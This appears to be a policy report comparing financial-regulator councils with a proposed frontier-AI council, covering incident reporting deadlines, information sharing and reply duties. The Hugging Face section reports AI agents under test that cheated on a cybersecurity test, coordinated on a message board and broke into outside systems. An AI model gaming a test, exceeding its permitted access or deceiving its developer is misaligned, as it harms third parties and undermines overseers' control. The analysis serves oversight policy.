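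Northern Rock was a mortgage lender that relied heavily on borrowing from other financial institutions. The Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report*, published in January 2008, called this business model reckless and held the bank's directors mainly responsible for its difficulties, which began in August 2007. At 8:30 pm on Thursday, September 13, the BBC reported that the bank had obtained emergency support from the Bank of England. Officials were still settling the terms and did not announce the loan until 7 the next morning. Long queues formed outside branches that day, the bank's website collapsed, and customers could not get through by phone. This was the first run on a British bank since Victorian times, and it lasted until the government promised on Monday to guarantee the deposits. The government nationalized the bank in February 2008.

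The MPs blamed the FSA for "a substantial failure of regulation" and said the tripartite system lacked clear leadership, The Independent reported. The FSA's failure is weak evidence about advisory committees, because the FSA already had the power to demand safer funding from Northern Rock and did not use it well. A more forceful committee might have asked the FSA about the bank earlier, but only if it had known there was a reason to ask.

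The 2004 exercise is better evidence, because the three authorities did find the problem. Edward Leigh, who chaired Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, said that the Treasury's lack of preparation had been evident since then but that "nothing much was done to remedy the weakness". Part of the remedy was a law creating a special procedure for taking over a failing bank while protecting its depositors. Britain had no such procedure, and Parliament did not pass a permanent one until 2009. Only the government could propose the law, and the other two authorities could not make the Treasury act faster. Leigh's committee asked officials to act swiftly on any shortcomings found in future tests, according to UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009).

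A duty to answer in writing might have helped here. The Treasury would have had to explain in 2004 or 2005 why it was not preparing legislation, and MPs could have questioned that explanation two years before the run. But the Treasury might have answered that a bank failure was unlikely and other bills were more urgent, and many MPs would probably have accepted that at the time.

The same three authorities worked together better once the Treasury had clearly taken charge. The National Audit Office's *The Nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) describes the Treasury working with the other two to contain the damage, and the nationalized bank made progress in repaying its emergency support during 2008. Mayes's *Lessons from the Northern Rock Episode* identifies coordination in a crisis as one of the main practical lessons. Mayes thought the theory of how to deal with a failing bank had held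 up well and that the problem was carrying it out.

After seeing the committee of equals fail, Parliament replaced it with a stronger body. The Financial Services Act 2012 created a Financial Policy Committee inside the Bank of England to identify systemic risks and act against them, according to the Bank's *FPC Summary and Record July 2026* (2026). This committee can direct the financial regulators on some matters and make recommendations on others.

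### Australia's Council of Financial Regulators

Australia has kept its Council of Financial Regulators as a committee of equals. Its members are the Reserve Bank; the Treasury; the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers; and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which polices markets and the treatment of customers. The council describes itself as a non-statutory body with no formal powers to regulate or decide policy. It meets quarterly and does much of its work in smaller groups, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Council of Financial Regulators*. Council discussions may inform members' decisions, but each member remains accountable for its own.

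In October 2021, when house prices were rising quickly, APRA told banks to check that new mortgage borrowers could afford an interest rate 3 percentage points above the one on their loan, up from 2.5 points. APRA acted after discussing the risk with the other members of the council. It could have made the same decision alone, so the case does not prove that the council changed anything. But the public support of the central bank and the Treasury probably made an unpopular decision easier to defend.

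The council was much less successful at getting two of its own members to cooperate. Kenneth Hayne, who led a public inquiry into misconduct in the financial industry, reported in 2019 that APRA and ASIC were hesitant to work together, and recommended forcing them to, according to Investor Daily's *Council of Financial Regulators discreetly update charter*. By then officials from the two agencies had been meeting in the council for two decades. The council responded by adding commitments to its charter to coordinate its members' dealings with financial institutions and other regulators, harmonize their reporting requirements, and involve outside agencies where appropriate. These changes are sensible, but the council should have made them without a public inquiry's prompting.

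Legal form can't explain why the British committee failed so visibly and the Australian council did not, because neither had a statutory basis. The Australian council may have avoided such a failure because it faced less severe crises. No Australian bank suffered a run like Northern Rock's, and in October 2008 the government guaranteed bank deposits and much of the banks' borrowing before anything similar could happen. Nobody knows how the council would have performed if its members had needed to agree on a rescue overnight.

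Members' powers are probably a better explanation. APRA could already take control of a failing bank under Australian law. The British authorities could use a loan from the Bank of England, a deposit insurance scheme that did not fully protect large savers, and ordinary insolvency law. A committee can help its members choose among the powers they have, but it can't give them new ones.

Leadership may have mattered too. In Australia the central bank chairs the council and provides its secretariat, so one institution with a large staff of economists prepares the meetings and follows them up. In Britain the Treasury chaired the committee, although the FSA knew most about individual banks and the Bank would have to provide the emergency loan. This explanation fits the MPs' complaint about unclear leadership. But with only two cases that differ in several ways, nobody can separate the effect of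 the chair from that of the law or of luck.

Both countries have since put more effort into preparation. The Australian council, for example, published an updated memorandum on crisis management alongside its new charter in July 2025 (Council of Financial Regulators, 2025).

### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It has ten voting members, most of them heads of financial regulators, and the Treasury Secretary chairs it. The law requires it to meet at least once a quarter and to report to Congress every year on risks to the financial system.

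Section 120 of the act gives FSOC its formal advisory role. *FSOC and Money Market Fund Reform* (2012), by the law firm Reed Smith, sets out the procedure. Before recommending stricter standards for a financial activity, FSOC must consult the agency concerned, ask for public comment and consider the cost to long-term economic growth. The agency does not have to adopt the standards, but if it declines, it must explain why in writing within 90 days. FSOC must tell Congress what it recommended and whether the agency followed the advice.

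FSOC is also more than an advisory body, because it can designate a nonbank financial company as a danger to the financial system. Designation puts the company under Federal Reserve supervision and stricter rules. In 2013 and 2014 FSOC designated the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife and the lender GE Capital. MetLife persuaded a court to cancel its designation in 2016, and by the end of 2018 FSOC had withdrawn the other three.

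Thomas's complaint that committees such as FSOC are cumbersome fits designation better than recommendation. Designation is slow because it requires a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary, and the company can ask for a hearing and then go to court. But FSOC prepared its first proposed recommendation in only a few weeks.

That proposal concerned money market funds, which invest in high-quality short-term debt and try to keep their share price at $1 (FSOC's 2014 annual report, excerpted by Crane Data, 2014). Many investors treat these funds like bank accounts, although the funds have no deposit insurance. If a fund's assets lose value, the first investors to withdraw still get $1 a share and those who stay bear the loss, so everyone has a reason to withdraw early. At the height of the 2008 crisis, investors withdrew heavily from prime funds, which hold corporate debt.

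In August 2012 Mary Schapiro, chairman of the SEC, which was responsible for money market funds, announced that she could not proceed with her staff's proposed reforms because three of the five commissioners did not support them. Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner then urged the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) to take up the issue, and it published proposed recommendations 47 days later, according to Morgan Lewis' *FSOC Turns Up the Heat on Money Market Fund Reform* (2012). JD Supra's *Money Market Funds FSOC Proposes Reform* (2012) reported that the November 13 vote was unanimous and was FSOC's first use of section 120. Schapiro was a voting member of FSOC, so she was in effect asking a council of other agencies to put pressure on her own colleagues.

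FSOC's *Proposed Recommendations Regarding Money Market Mutual Fund Reform* (2012) offered three options:

- let the share price move with the value of the fund's assets
- keep the $1 price, but make the fund hold a reserve of up to 1 percent against losses and delay repayment of the last 3 percent of a large investor's money
- keep the $1 price, but require a reserve of 3 percent, possibly with other safeguards

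On November 30 the SEC's staff published a study of the funds. At the request of the SEC's chairman, FSOC then extended its comment period to February 15, 2013, partly so that the public could consider the study (U.S. Treasury, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Extends Comment Period for Proposed Recommendations*, 2013). The SEC proposed its own rules that June and adopted a version of them in July 2014 by three votes to two. Prime funds for institutional investors had to let their share price move, which was close to FSOC's first option. The SEC also let funds charge a fee for withdrawals or suspend them in a crisis. Funds had until October 14, 2016, to comply fully.

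This is the strongest evidence from financial regulation that a council can change what a regulator does. The SEC had refused to act, a council pressed it in public, and less than two years later the SEC adopted a substantial part of the council's proposals. The subtitle of Reed Smith's October 2012 analysis, "A Path to Nowhere", looks too pessimistic in hindsight.

But besides FSOC's advice, the SEC also had a new chair and a new staff study that answered questions skeptical commissioners had raised. Cochran, Freeman and Clark give a detailed account of what led to the SEC's decision in *Money Market Fund Reform*, though they are not neutral, since their law firm represented a large manager of money market funds in the debate for more than four years.

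The case is further complicated because FSOC, unlike a purely advisory council, could threaten to designate companies for supervision by the Federal Reserve. Reed Smith noted that money market funds and their managers were arguably the sort of company that FSOC could designate, and Geithner had raised that possibility when he asked the council to act. A commissioner who disliked the recommendation might still have preferred an SEC rule to Federal Reserve supervision.

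The case also never tested the duty to reply. After the SEC began to act, FSOC did not finalize its proposal, so the 90-day deadline never started and the SEC never had to write a letter of refusal. The pressure on the SEC came from the formal public proposal and from what FSOC might do next.

The new rules did not solve the problem either. Investors fled prime funds again in March 2020, and the Federal Reserve had to support the market. In 2023 the SEC removed the funds' ability to suspend withdrawals, which had given nervous investors a reason to withdraw early. Suspending withdrawals had not been among FSOC's three options. The council had gotten the regulator to act but had little control over the details.

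The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined FSOC several times. In 2012 it said the recommendations in FSOC's annual report should be more specific, each naming an agency and a time frame. In 2016 it found that FSOC's powers did not match its mission, because Congress expected the council to respond to threats to the financial system, but the council could often only recommend that others act on risks that spread across many firms. The GAO suggested that Congress consider changing the council's mission, its powers or its members' powers.

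### The European Systemic Risk Board

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) is a purer test of whether advice changes what regulators do when its recipients must reply. The EU created it in 2010 to watch for risks across the financial system. It can send warnings and recommendations to governments, national regulators and EU bodies, but it cannot designate firms or give orders.

An ESRB warning only describes a danger, but an authority that receives a recommendation must, in the ESRB's phrase, "act or explain". The ESRB then grades the response on a scale from fully compliant to non-compliant. If the authority has not acted, the ESRB judges whether its explanation is sufficient. The ESRB can publish its assessment, and it can inform the EU's finance ministers if it is dissatisfied.

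Housing roughly illustrates the difference between a warning and a recommendation. In November 2016 the ESRB published warnings to eight countries about risks from house prices and household debt. In 2019 it concluded that six of the eight had still not dealt with the risks adequately, and sent recommendations to Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden.

In December 2019, after the recommendation, Luxembourg's parliament passed a law that allowed regulators to limit mortgages relative to the value of a home. The limits took effect in January 2021. But the bill had been before parliament since 2017, well before the recommendation. The ESRB's 2016 warning may have encouraged it, and so may rapidly rising house prices, which Luxembourg's officials could see for themselves.

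Even a grade of "fully compliant" from the ESRB means only that a country's policy matches the recommendation, not that the recommendation caused it. The governors of the national central banks also sit on the ESRB's board, so they help choose recommendations that they or their colleagues at home will have to carry out. A board that avoided difficult requests would get better compliance grades than one that made them. A similar system for AI should therefore record what each agency planned to do before the council gave its advice, because the change in those plans would be better evidence of the council's influence than the agency's final grade.

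### The Financial Stability Board's letter on frontier AI

In 2026 one of these financial bodies, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), gave advice on frontier AI itself. The FSB coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions but has no legal power over them. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, is also the governor of the Bank of England.

On August 31 the FSB (2026) published a letter from Bailey to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors before their meeting in Asheville, North Carolina. Bailey considered cyberattacks the most immediate danger from frontier models. He warned that AI could change the speed, scale and economics of an attack, and that the financial sector's dependence on a few powerful technology companies could undermine confidence in the whole market, as Seers reported for Reuters. He added that an incident would not stop at national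 borders, so a country with weak defenses could endanger others that used the same suppliers.

He asked financial firms to prepare for severe disruption at several companies at once, and to make sure they could rebuild their most important systems from scratch. He asked governments to prioritize the safe release and deployment of models. He wrote that many jurisdictions "do not have the protocols in place" to manage this, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability*.

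The immediate response was modest. China dissented at the Asheville meeting, which ended with a statement from the chair. The G20 Research Group, which tracks the G20's promises, counted 41 commitments in the statement, including one on AI and another related to it. The finance ministers had largely left AI to a separate meeting of innovation ministers. According to CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026), the statement supported investment in AI and other technologies, called for managing the risks to finance, and noted that AI could improve cyber defenses.

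Several national and regional measures came soon before or after Bailey's letter, but it is hard to credit the letter with any of them. On the day it came out, the press was already reporting that the European Central Bank had told eurozone banks to submit plans by October 31 for dealing with the threat from new models. In a joint statement in May, the UK Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA had told British companies to prepare for attacks using frontier AI, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). On September 2, two days after the letter, the FCA published a review of how firms were using and preparing for such models, and the Bank published an article on building the tools and controls around them. The regulators could hardly have written these in two days, and neither publication introduced new rules or guidance,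 according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* (2026).

In October the finance ministers of the G7, a smaller group of advanced economies, approved joint exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks. The finance ministries and central banks will use the results to revise their crisis manuals, according to The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*. The exercises are a useful step, and the Treasury's experience after 2004 is a good reason to check in a year which manuals have changed. But the ministers' deputies had already been discussing the idea, and there is no clear evidence that it came from the letter.

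The FSB's own follow-up, published on October 15, was also about the firms that use AI. It recommended twelve practices for financial institutions. Four concern how boards and managers should oversee AI, and eight concern managing its risks from first use to retirement, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). After consulting the public, the FSB dropped an earlier suggestion that firms treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". In the final version, it tells banks that AI agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

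Almost all of this activity responds to Bailey's request to financial firms, and very little responds to his request about releasing models safely. The most likely reason is that financial regulators can already tell a bank to improve its backups, but most of them have no power to tell a developer how to test or release a model.

Bailey has been cautious about extending those laws. In an article on September 30 he called for rigorous testing before and after models are deployed, but said regulation was "not, in my view, the right place to start", as The National's *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (2026) reported. He thought a more formal system might well emerge over time, but that governments should first learn from incidents and near misses and establish "credible points of intervention". This order is reasonable if developers cooperate, but intervention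 is credible against a developer that doesn't cooperate only if someone has the power to intervene.

### How much carries over to frontier AI

The councils in finance advised agencies that had the power to act on the advice. The SEC could write rules for money market funds, and APRA could tighten mortgage lending with a letter to the banks. Where an agency lacked the necessary power, as in Britain before 2007, a committee could point out that the power was missing but could not grant it.

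Regulators of frontier AI lack the power to act on a council's recommendation more often than financial regulators do. Suppose a British council recommended that no developer release a model without testing whether it could help to make a biological weapon. The four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum could all agree, but neither they nor the AI Security Institute could impose the test. In the United States, the Commerce Department could use export controls to keep some users from a model, but that would be a clumsy way to require a test. In the European Union, the recommendation would clearly go to the European Commission.

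The British regulators could only reply that they have no authority, and the 2004 exercise shows that such an answer may achieve little if nobody in government has to act on it. A frontier AI council should therefore send its findings on missing powers to the legislature as well as to its members.

A council would be more likely to influence AI regulators that already have powers, such as the state offices and attorneys general. If it persuaded them to prioritize the same kind of risk, their decisions would resemble APRA's change to mortgage lending, in which one agency used an existing power with the support of the others. Those decisions would give the states better information about developers, but would not give anyone the authority to stop a release.

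Councils of bank supervisors also have more information to share than a council of AI regulators would. Bank supervisors have decades of data and can question a bank's staff whenever they like, while most AI regulators see only what developers send them or agree to show them. If five agencies each have the same summary of a company's safety tests, they will learn little from each other by meeting.

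Financial regulators can also influence developers through their customers. If the FCA expected every bank to get certain test results before using a model, a developer that wanted to sell to banks would have a strong reason to produce them. This could be much more effective if several regulators acted together, because losing the business of five industries would hurt a developer more than losing one. But customers have no influence over a model that a company uses only internally. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 happened during the companies' own tests, and no rule for banks would have covered them.

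Britain has a more direct power that it has been slow to use. Once the Treasury designates a technology supplier as a critical third party, financial regulators can set standards for it. The law covers suppliers on which many financial firms depend. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee, complained in April 2026 that these powers were "sitting unused". A Treasury minister, Lucy Rigby, told the committee that the government expected to make its first designations that year but would not say which companies it was considering. Regulators could recommend a developer for designation, but they could not set standards for it under this law until the Treasury designated it.

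## Which meeting, reporting and information-sharing duties help

A council's founding law can set how soon a minister must be told about a problem, who else must be told, and who will ask a year later what happened, although it can't make the minister use a neglected power. A voluntary forum can write most of the same duties into its charter, but its members can later drop them.

In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published eight leading practices for federal agencies that work together. Agencies should define common outcomes, ensure accountability, bridge their different cultures, sustain leadership, clarify roles, include the relevant participants, pool resources and information, and keep their written agreements up to date. The list is a good guide to what tends to go wrong, but it is based on audits and expert opinion rather than a controlled comparison of groups that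 did and didn't follow it. It also doesn't specify how often a group should meet or how quickly its members should reply, which both matter a great deal for frontier AI.

### Attendance and staff

If agency heads have to attend meetings themselves, they can't send delegates who must ask their superiors before agreeing to anything. But the council will probably meet less often, because it's hard to find a time when a dozen busy people are all free.

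The evidence for requiring agency heads to attend is mixed. Officials from Australia's bank supervisor and its markets regulator sat on the same council for two decades and were still hesitant to work together. In Washington in August 2026, three very senior officials were leading the work on frontier models, and companies still didn't know who was in charge. Senior officials' involvement helps little until someone has decided who does what. A sensible compromise is for agency heads to attend twice a year, and whenever the council discusses a recommendation to their own agency. A named deputy with authority to commit the agency can attend the other meetings. Publishing the attendance list is easy and makes repeated absences embarrassing.

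A funded secretariat prevents a different failure, in which members agree on a task and nobody does it before the next meeting. The Australian council can draw on the central bank's staff, whereas Britain's DRCF relied on staff whom the individual regulators employed and could recall. A council probably could not track incidents or chase replies without a secretariat, though neither case proves that having one improves decisions.

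The main cost is financial. Two good AI engineers would cost $2 million a year at the benchmark of $1 million each, and the council would compete for them with the offices that test models. The secretariat should therefore employ only enough technical staff to understand other people's tests. If the law fixes each agency's contribution, an agency that dislikes the council's advice can't withhold its share.

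### Regular and emergency meetings

Regular meetings keep a council active when its members are busy or disagree, but they are too slow for most incidents. If an incident is equally likely on any day, the average wait until the next meeting is half the time between meetings. Four evenly spaced meetings a year are about 91 days apart, so the wait averages about 46 days and can be as long as 91.

The wait can be longer in practice, because a law that requires a meeting "at least once a quarter" allows one on January 1 and the next on June 30, 180 days later. Uneven gaps also raise the average wait, because more incidents fall in the long ones. The average is the sum of the squared gaps divided by twice the sum of the gaps. With gaps of 60, 120, 60 and 125 days, it is 51 days, compared with 46 if the gaps were equal. A limit of 100 days between meetings would prevent this with almost no added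 burden.

Monthly meetings would cut the average wait to about 15 days, but members would have to prepare for three times as many meetings and would have little to discuss at many of them. Emergency meetings would work better. The law could require deputies to hold a call within 72 hours of a trigger, with the heads joining if a decision is needed. The main drawback is false alarms, but each would take little time because only the deputies would have to join the call.

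Which incidents trigger a report matters more than the 72-hour deadline, because a council can discuss only the incidents it knows about, and those will depend largely on what developers must report.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The three state acts, the FRONTIER Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all set deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

| Rule | Ordinary deadline | Clock starts when the developer | Recipient | If life is in imminent danger |
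|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** (California, in force) | 15 days | discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police |
| **RAISE Act** (New York, from January 2027) | 72 hours | determines, or has facts for a reasonable belief, that one occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Same as California |
| **SB 315** (Illinois, from January 2027) | 72 hours | has facts for a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Same as California |
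| **FRONTIER Act** (federal bill) | 72 hours | has facts for a reasonable belief | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; state attorneys general who opt in | 24 hours, to law enforcement |
| **EU code of practice** (voluntary) | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, up to 15 for other incidents | becomes aware | AI Office | No separate rule |

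The American texts set one deadline for every incident that poses no imminent risk of death or injury. The European deadlines depend on the kind of harm, as BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explain. The EU code is voluntary in that a developer can comply with the AI Act in another way, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

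A first report is often wrong or incomplete, so the rules on later reports also matter. A developer that learns more "may" file an amended report under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), and the other two state acts use the same word. The EU code requires an update every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Developers that sign the code must also check the press, research papers and incident databases for incidents involving their models, and give outsiders a clear way to report them.

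When reporting deadlines are short, a developer may have to describe an event before it understands it. The European Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with how European privacy law treats data breaches, but cautions that the principle may not hold in practice. Developers have more reason to worry in Illinois, where the Attorney General both receives the report and can sue.

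### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack to July 11–13. KQED reported that Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours, and that the company said this matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been expecting. On July 20, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and said so publicly within days.

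The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Fortune (2026). About 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and 700 joined the attack, Mission Local reported. On July 28 Reuters reported that the attack had spread beyond Hugging Face and compromised a customer of a second company, Modal Labs, according to press reports collected in the AI Incident Database.

If OpenAI's duty to report began on July 20, the deadlines would have been as follows:

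- **July 23** for the New York office, the two Illinois offices and the federal Under Secretary, if those rules had been in force
- **July 25** for the EU's AI Office, if the attack was a serious cybersecurity breach
- **August 4** for California's Office of Emergency Services, if the attack was a critical safety incident

Only California's act was in force. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI, which examined all three state acts, considered it "far from clear" whether the attack qualified.

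The doubt mainly concerns the fourth kind of incident in the acts, a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not their honesty, so the exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception arguably doesn't apply. Somebody would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition, so a 72-hour deadline would have made no difference if their officials had read the definition as California's did. Under the FRONTIER Act's broader definition, the Under Secretary would probably have received a report.

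The European case is also uncertain because the AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and KQED reported that one of the models involved hadn't been released. OpenAI might have argued that this part of the attack fell outside the rules. The Commission couldn't yet fine a developer for being late either, because its enforcement powers didn't begin until August 2.

Suppose the United States had had a council that met every quarter and received whatever its members received. If it met on the first day of February, May, August and November, it could have discussed the attack by August 1, 12 days after OpenAI identified its agents. If it met on the first day of each calendar quarter, it would have had to wait 73 days, until October 1. With meetings on July 15 and October 15, it would have had to wait 87 days. In the last two cases, the California legislature would have held its hearing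 months before the council could discuss the attack.

If a report had been due within 72 hours and an emergency meeting within 72 hours of that report, the council would have met by July 26. But if the meeting had depended on California's definition, it would never have happened, because by the state's reading there was nothing to report. The council's grounds for meeting should therefore be broader than the legal definition. Any two members should be able to call a meeting based on a credible public report.

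With that rule, Hugging Face's announcement could have led to a meeting by July 19, while nobody outside OpenAI knew whose agents were involved. The council could have asked every frontier developer to check its logs. OpenAI made the discovery itself a day later, so the gain would have been small in this case, but it could be much larger with a developer that wasn't looking.

Requiring emergency meetings generally saves more time than shortening the reporting deadline. If a developer takes the full 15 days to report an incident and the council meets quarterly, members discuss it an average of 61 days after its discovery. Cutting the reporting deadline to 72 hours reduces this to 49 days. Keeping the 15-day deadline but adding an emergency meeting within 72 hours of the report reduces it to 18 days, and doing both reduces it to six.

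California may also learn less from the attack than it could. Members of the public can report an incident to the state, but the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to review their reports. The office's first yearly report to the legislature is due on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. That report covers only critical safety incidents, so it may omit the best-known AI incident of the year. By the same date, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the act's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It doesn't have to do the same for the definition of a critical safety incident.

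OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the act, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. New York may not need a new law to add reporting requirements, because the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lets the state's office add them by regulation where they would help safety and transparency.

### The Medicare portal

Telling the government was the slow step after a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on June 18. The Australian government received notice on September 10, 84 days later. A quarterly council that then waited the average 46 days for its next meeting would have met 130 days after the access. An emergency meeting 72 hours after the notice would still have come 87 days after the access.

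A 72-hour deadline that ran from June 18 would have expired on June 21, and California's 15-day deadline on July 3. But the American deadlines all start when the developer discovers the incident or has reason to believe it occurred, not at the moment of access, so a developer that monitors its agents badly can comply with a 72-hour rule and still report months after the incident. The two dates don't show how much of the 84 days passed before anyone noticed. A council should ask how long the incident took to discover and how long the developer then took to report it, because slow discovery calls for better monitoring and slow reporting calls for a stricter deadline.

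The case also exposes a gap in notification, since none of the three state acts requires a developer to inform a foreign government or the victim. Of the acts' provisions for sharing information, only New York's might be broad enough to allow sharing with a foreign government. If an American council had a standing contact in each allied government, it could fill this gap with one call, provided the law allowed it to share what it knew.

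### What members may tell one another

Members may be legally unable to share a report even when they want to. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets unless the law authorizes it. An information gateway is a legal provision that gives this authorization. The FTC, for example, may give confidential material to other law enforcement agencies that certify they will keep it confidential.

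The state acts have different rules for sharing incident reports, and the differences would affect a council. California's officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security before sharing a report, and the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly uses the same phrase. New York's officials may consider those risks but don't have to, and the need to coordinate with other agencies is one of the factors in favor of sharing. New York can clearly send a report to its counterpart in California, but California's list of recipients doesn't include another state's regulator.

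A memorandum of understanding can make sharing routine where the law already permits it. It can specify the contact in each agency, the format, the deadline and how the recipient must store the document. It can't authorize a disclosure that a statute forbids, so California and New York couldn't make sharing between them mutual by signing one. California's legislature would have to add other states' regulators to the list of permitted recipients.

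The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, takes a better approach because it keeps the June draft's automatic sharing with state attorneys general who opt in. The bill directs the Under Secretary to limit access to staff with a specific need to know, but state offices would need equally good security for their copies.

All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and New York extends the exemption to reports that its office sends to another governmental body. But New York can't change California's or the federal government's records laws, so a sender has to check the recipient's law too. CalMatters (2025) reported that California may also redact what the company calls trade secrets before it passes a report to its legislature.

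Companies have an incentive to claim too much confidentiality, and a council could help by assigning someone to check their claims. Under the FRONTIER Act, an attorney general who thinks a redaction in a private verifier's report is too broad can ask the Under Secretary to review it, and the Under Secretary has 30 days to decide. A council's secretariat could similarly review redactions in the documents its members exchange.

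Classified material is harder to share. Members need a security clearance, a reason to know the specific information, and a secure room to discuss it in. State officials often lack clearances, so one classified item can exclude them from a whole meeting. The usual solution is to split the meeting and have the agency that owns the information write an unclassified summary for everyone else. If the NSA found that a model could break into a type of industrial control system, it could leave the method out of the summary and say only that operators of those systems should restrict the model. A summary that is too vague would be useless, so the law should require the agency to state what recipients should do.

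### When the Federal Advisory Committee Act applies

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 to stop private interests from quietly advising the government. It applies when the president or an agency sets up or uses a group to obtain advice, unless every member is a full-time or permanent part-time federal employee.

State members complicate this. Another law exempts meetings held only between federal officials and elected state, local or tribal officials, or employees authorized to act for them, if the meetings concern federal programs in which the levels of government share responsibility. The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois are elected, but the acts they enforce are state laws, so a council on frontier AI might not qualify.

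Giving an academic or an OpenAI executive a seat would clearly bring the council under the act, unless Congress exempted it. The council would then need a charter, a balanced membership and a federal official at every meeting. It would normally have to announce meetings 15 days ahead, open them to the public and keep minutes. It could close a session to discuss trade secrets or state secrets, and give less notice in exceptional circumstances if it explained why.

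These duties are reasonable for a panel of outside advisers but awkward for regulators trying to meet within 72 hours. Congress can exempt the council by law, as it did for the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which has state regulators among its nonvoting members. Or the council can exclude outsiders from membership and invite them to give their views individually, since the act covers groups that give collective advice. The second option needs no legislation and keeps developers out of discussions about whether to investigate them.

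### Minutes and annual reports

Published minutes let outsiders see whether a council is discussing serious risks or avoiding them in favor of easier subjects. The main drawback is that members may speak less frankly.

The best evidence on publishing records of meetings comes from the Federal Reserve's interest rate committee, whose members learned in 1993 that the public would eventually be able to read transcripts of their meetings. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compared what members said before and after. It found that they became both more disciplined and more conformist, and its measure of members' influence suggested that the gain in discipline was larger. Minutes reveal much less than transcripts, so their effects in both directions are probably weaker. Within about a month of each meeting, a council could publish who attended, what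 members discussed and decided, and who dissented, while leaving out companies' secrets and who made particular remarks.

An annual report is mainly for the legislature, which needs to know which powers are missing. It is too slow for emergencies, since on average six months pass between an incident and the next report.

The yearly reports required by the state acts can contain little detail. They must be anonymized and aggregated, and they can't compromise trade secrets or security. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so even an anonymous description may identify one, and cautious officials may publish only a number and a few general sentences. New York's and Illinois's reports must also include any recommended changes to the law, which may be the more useful part. A council's report should have a confidential annex for the legislators responsible for AI. It should also list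 incidents that narrowly missed the legal definition, a rule that would require California's first report to mention the Hugging Face incident.

### Replies, open recommendations and expiry

Reply deadlines stop agencies from silently ignoring advice, and they have a longer record in American transportation than in AI or finance. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't make rules, and the Transportation Secretary must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days. The board has long reported that recipients adopt more than 80 percent of its recommendations. That figure is self-reported, and the board's advice usually follows an accident that the public has heard about, so a council warning about a harm that hasn't happened should expect a lower adoption rate.

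A single deadline for answering advice does not suit frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act gives a developer 14 days to answer a private verifier, but only seven if new information has undermined an earlier assessment. A council could likewise give regulators 90 days to answer ordinary advice and 14 to answer advice it marks as urgent. Writing the answers would take officials' time, but the council can limit this by making fewer recommendations.

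A public register of open recommendations prevents people from forgetting the problems they have found, as people in Britain more or less did after the banking exercise of 2004. GAO keeps such a list of its own recommendations, and in most recent years it has found that agencies had carried out about three-quarters of them within four years. Nobody knows how many they would have carried out without the list, but a register costs so little that even a small effect would justify it. The secretariat should check that an agency has done what it promised before closing an entry, because agencies have an incentive to declare success early.

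The last duty is a review or expiry date, which keeps a useless council from surviving. An expiry date puts the burden on the council's supporters to show that it works, but it can also end something useful by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats, lapsed at the end of September 2025 when Congress failed to renew it, and Congress revived it that November. An information gateway should therefore be permanent, with a review after three years. An expiry date is less dangerous for the council, because its members keep their own powers if it disappears, but an agency that dislikes a recommendation could wait for the council to expire. An independent review that the legislature must debate would avoid this problem.

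### A model set of duties

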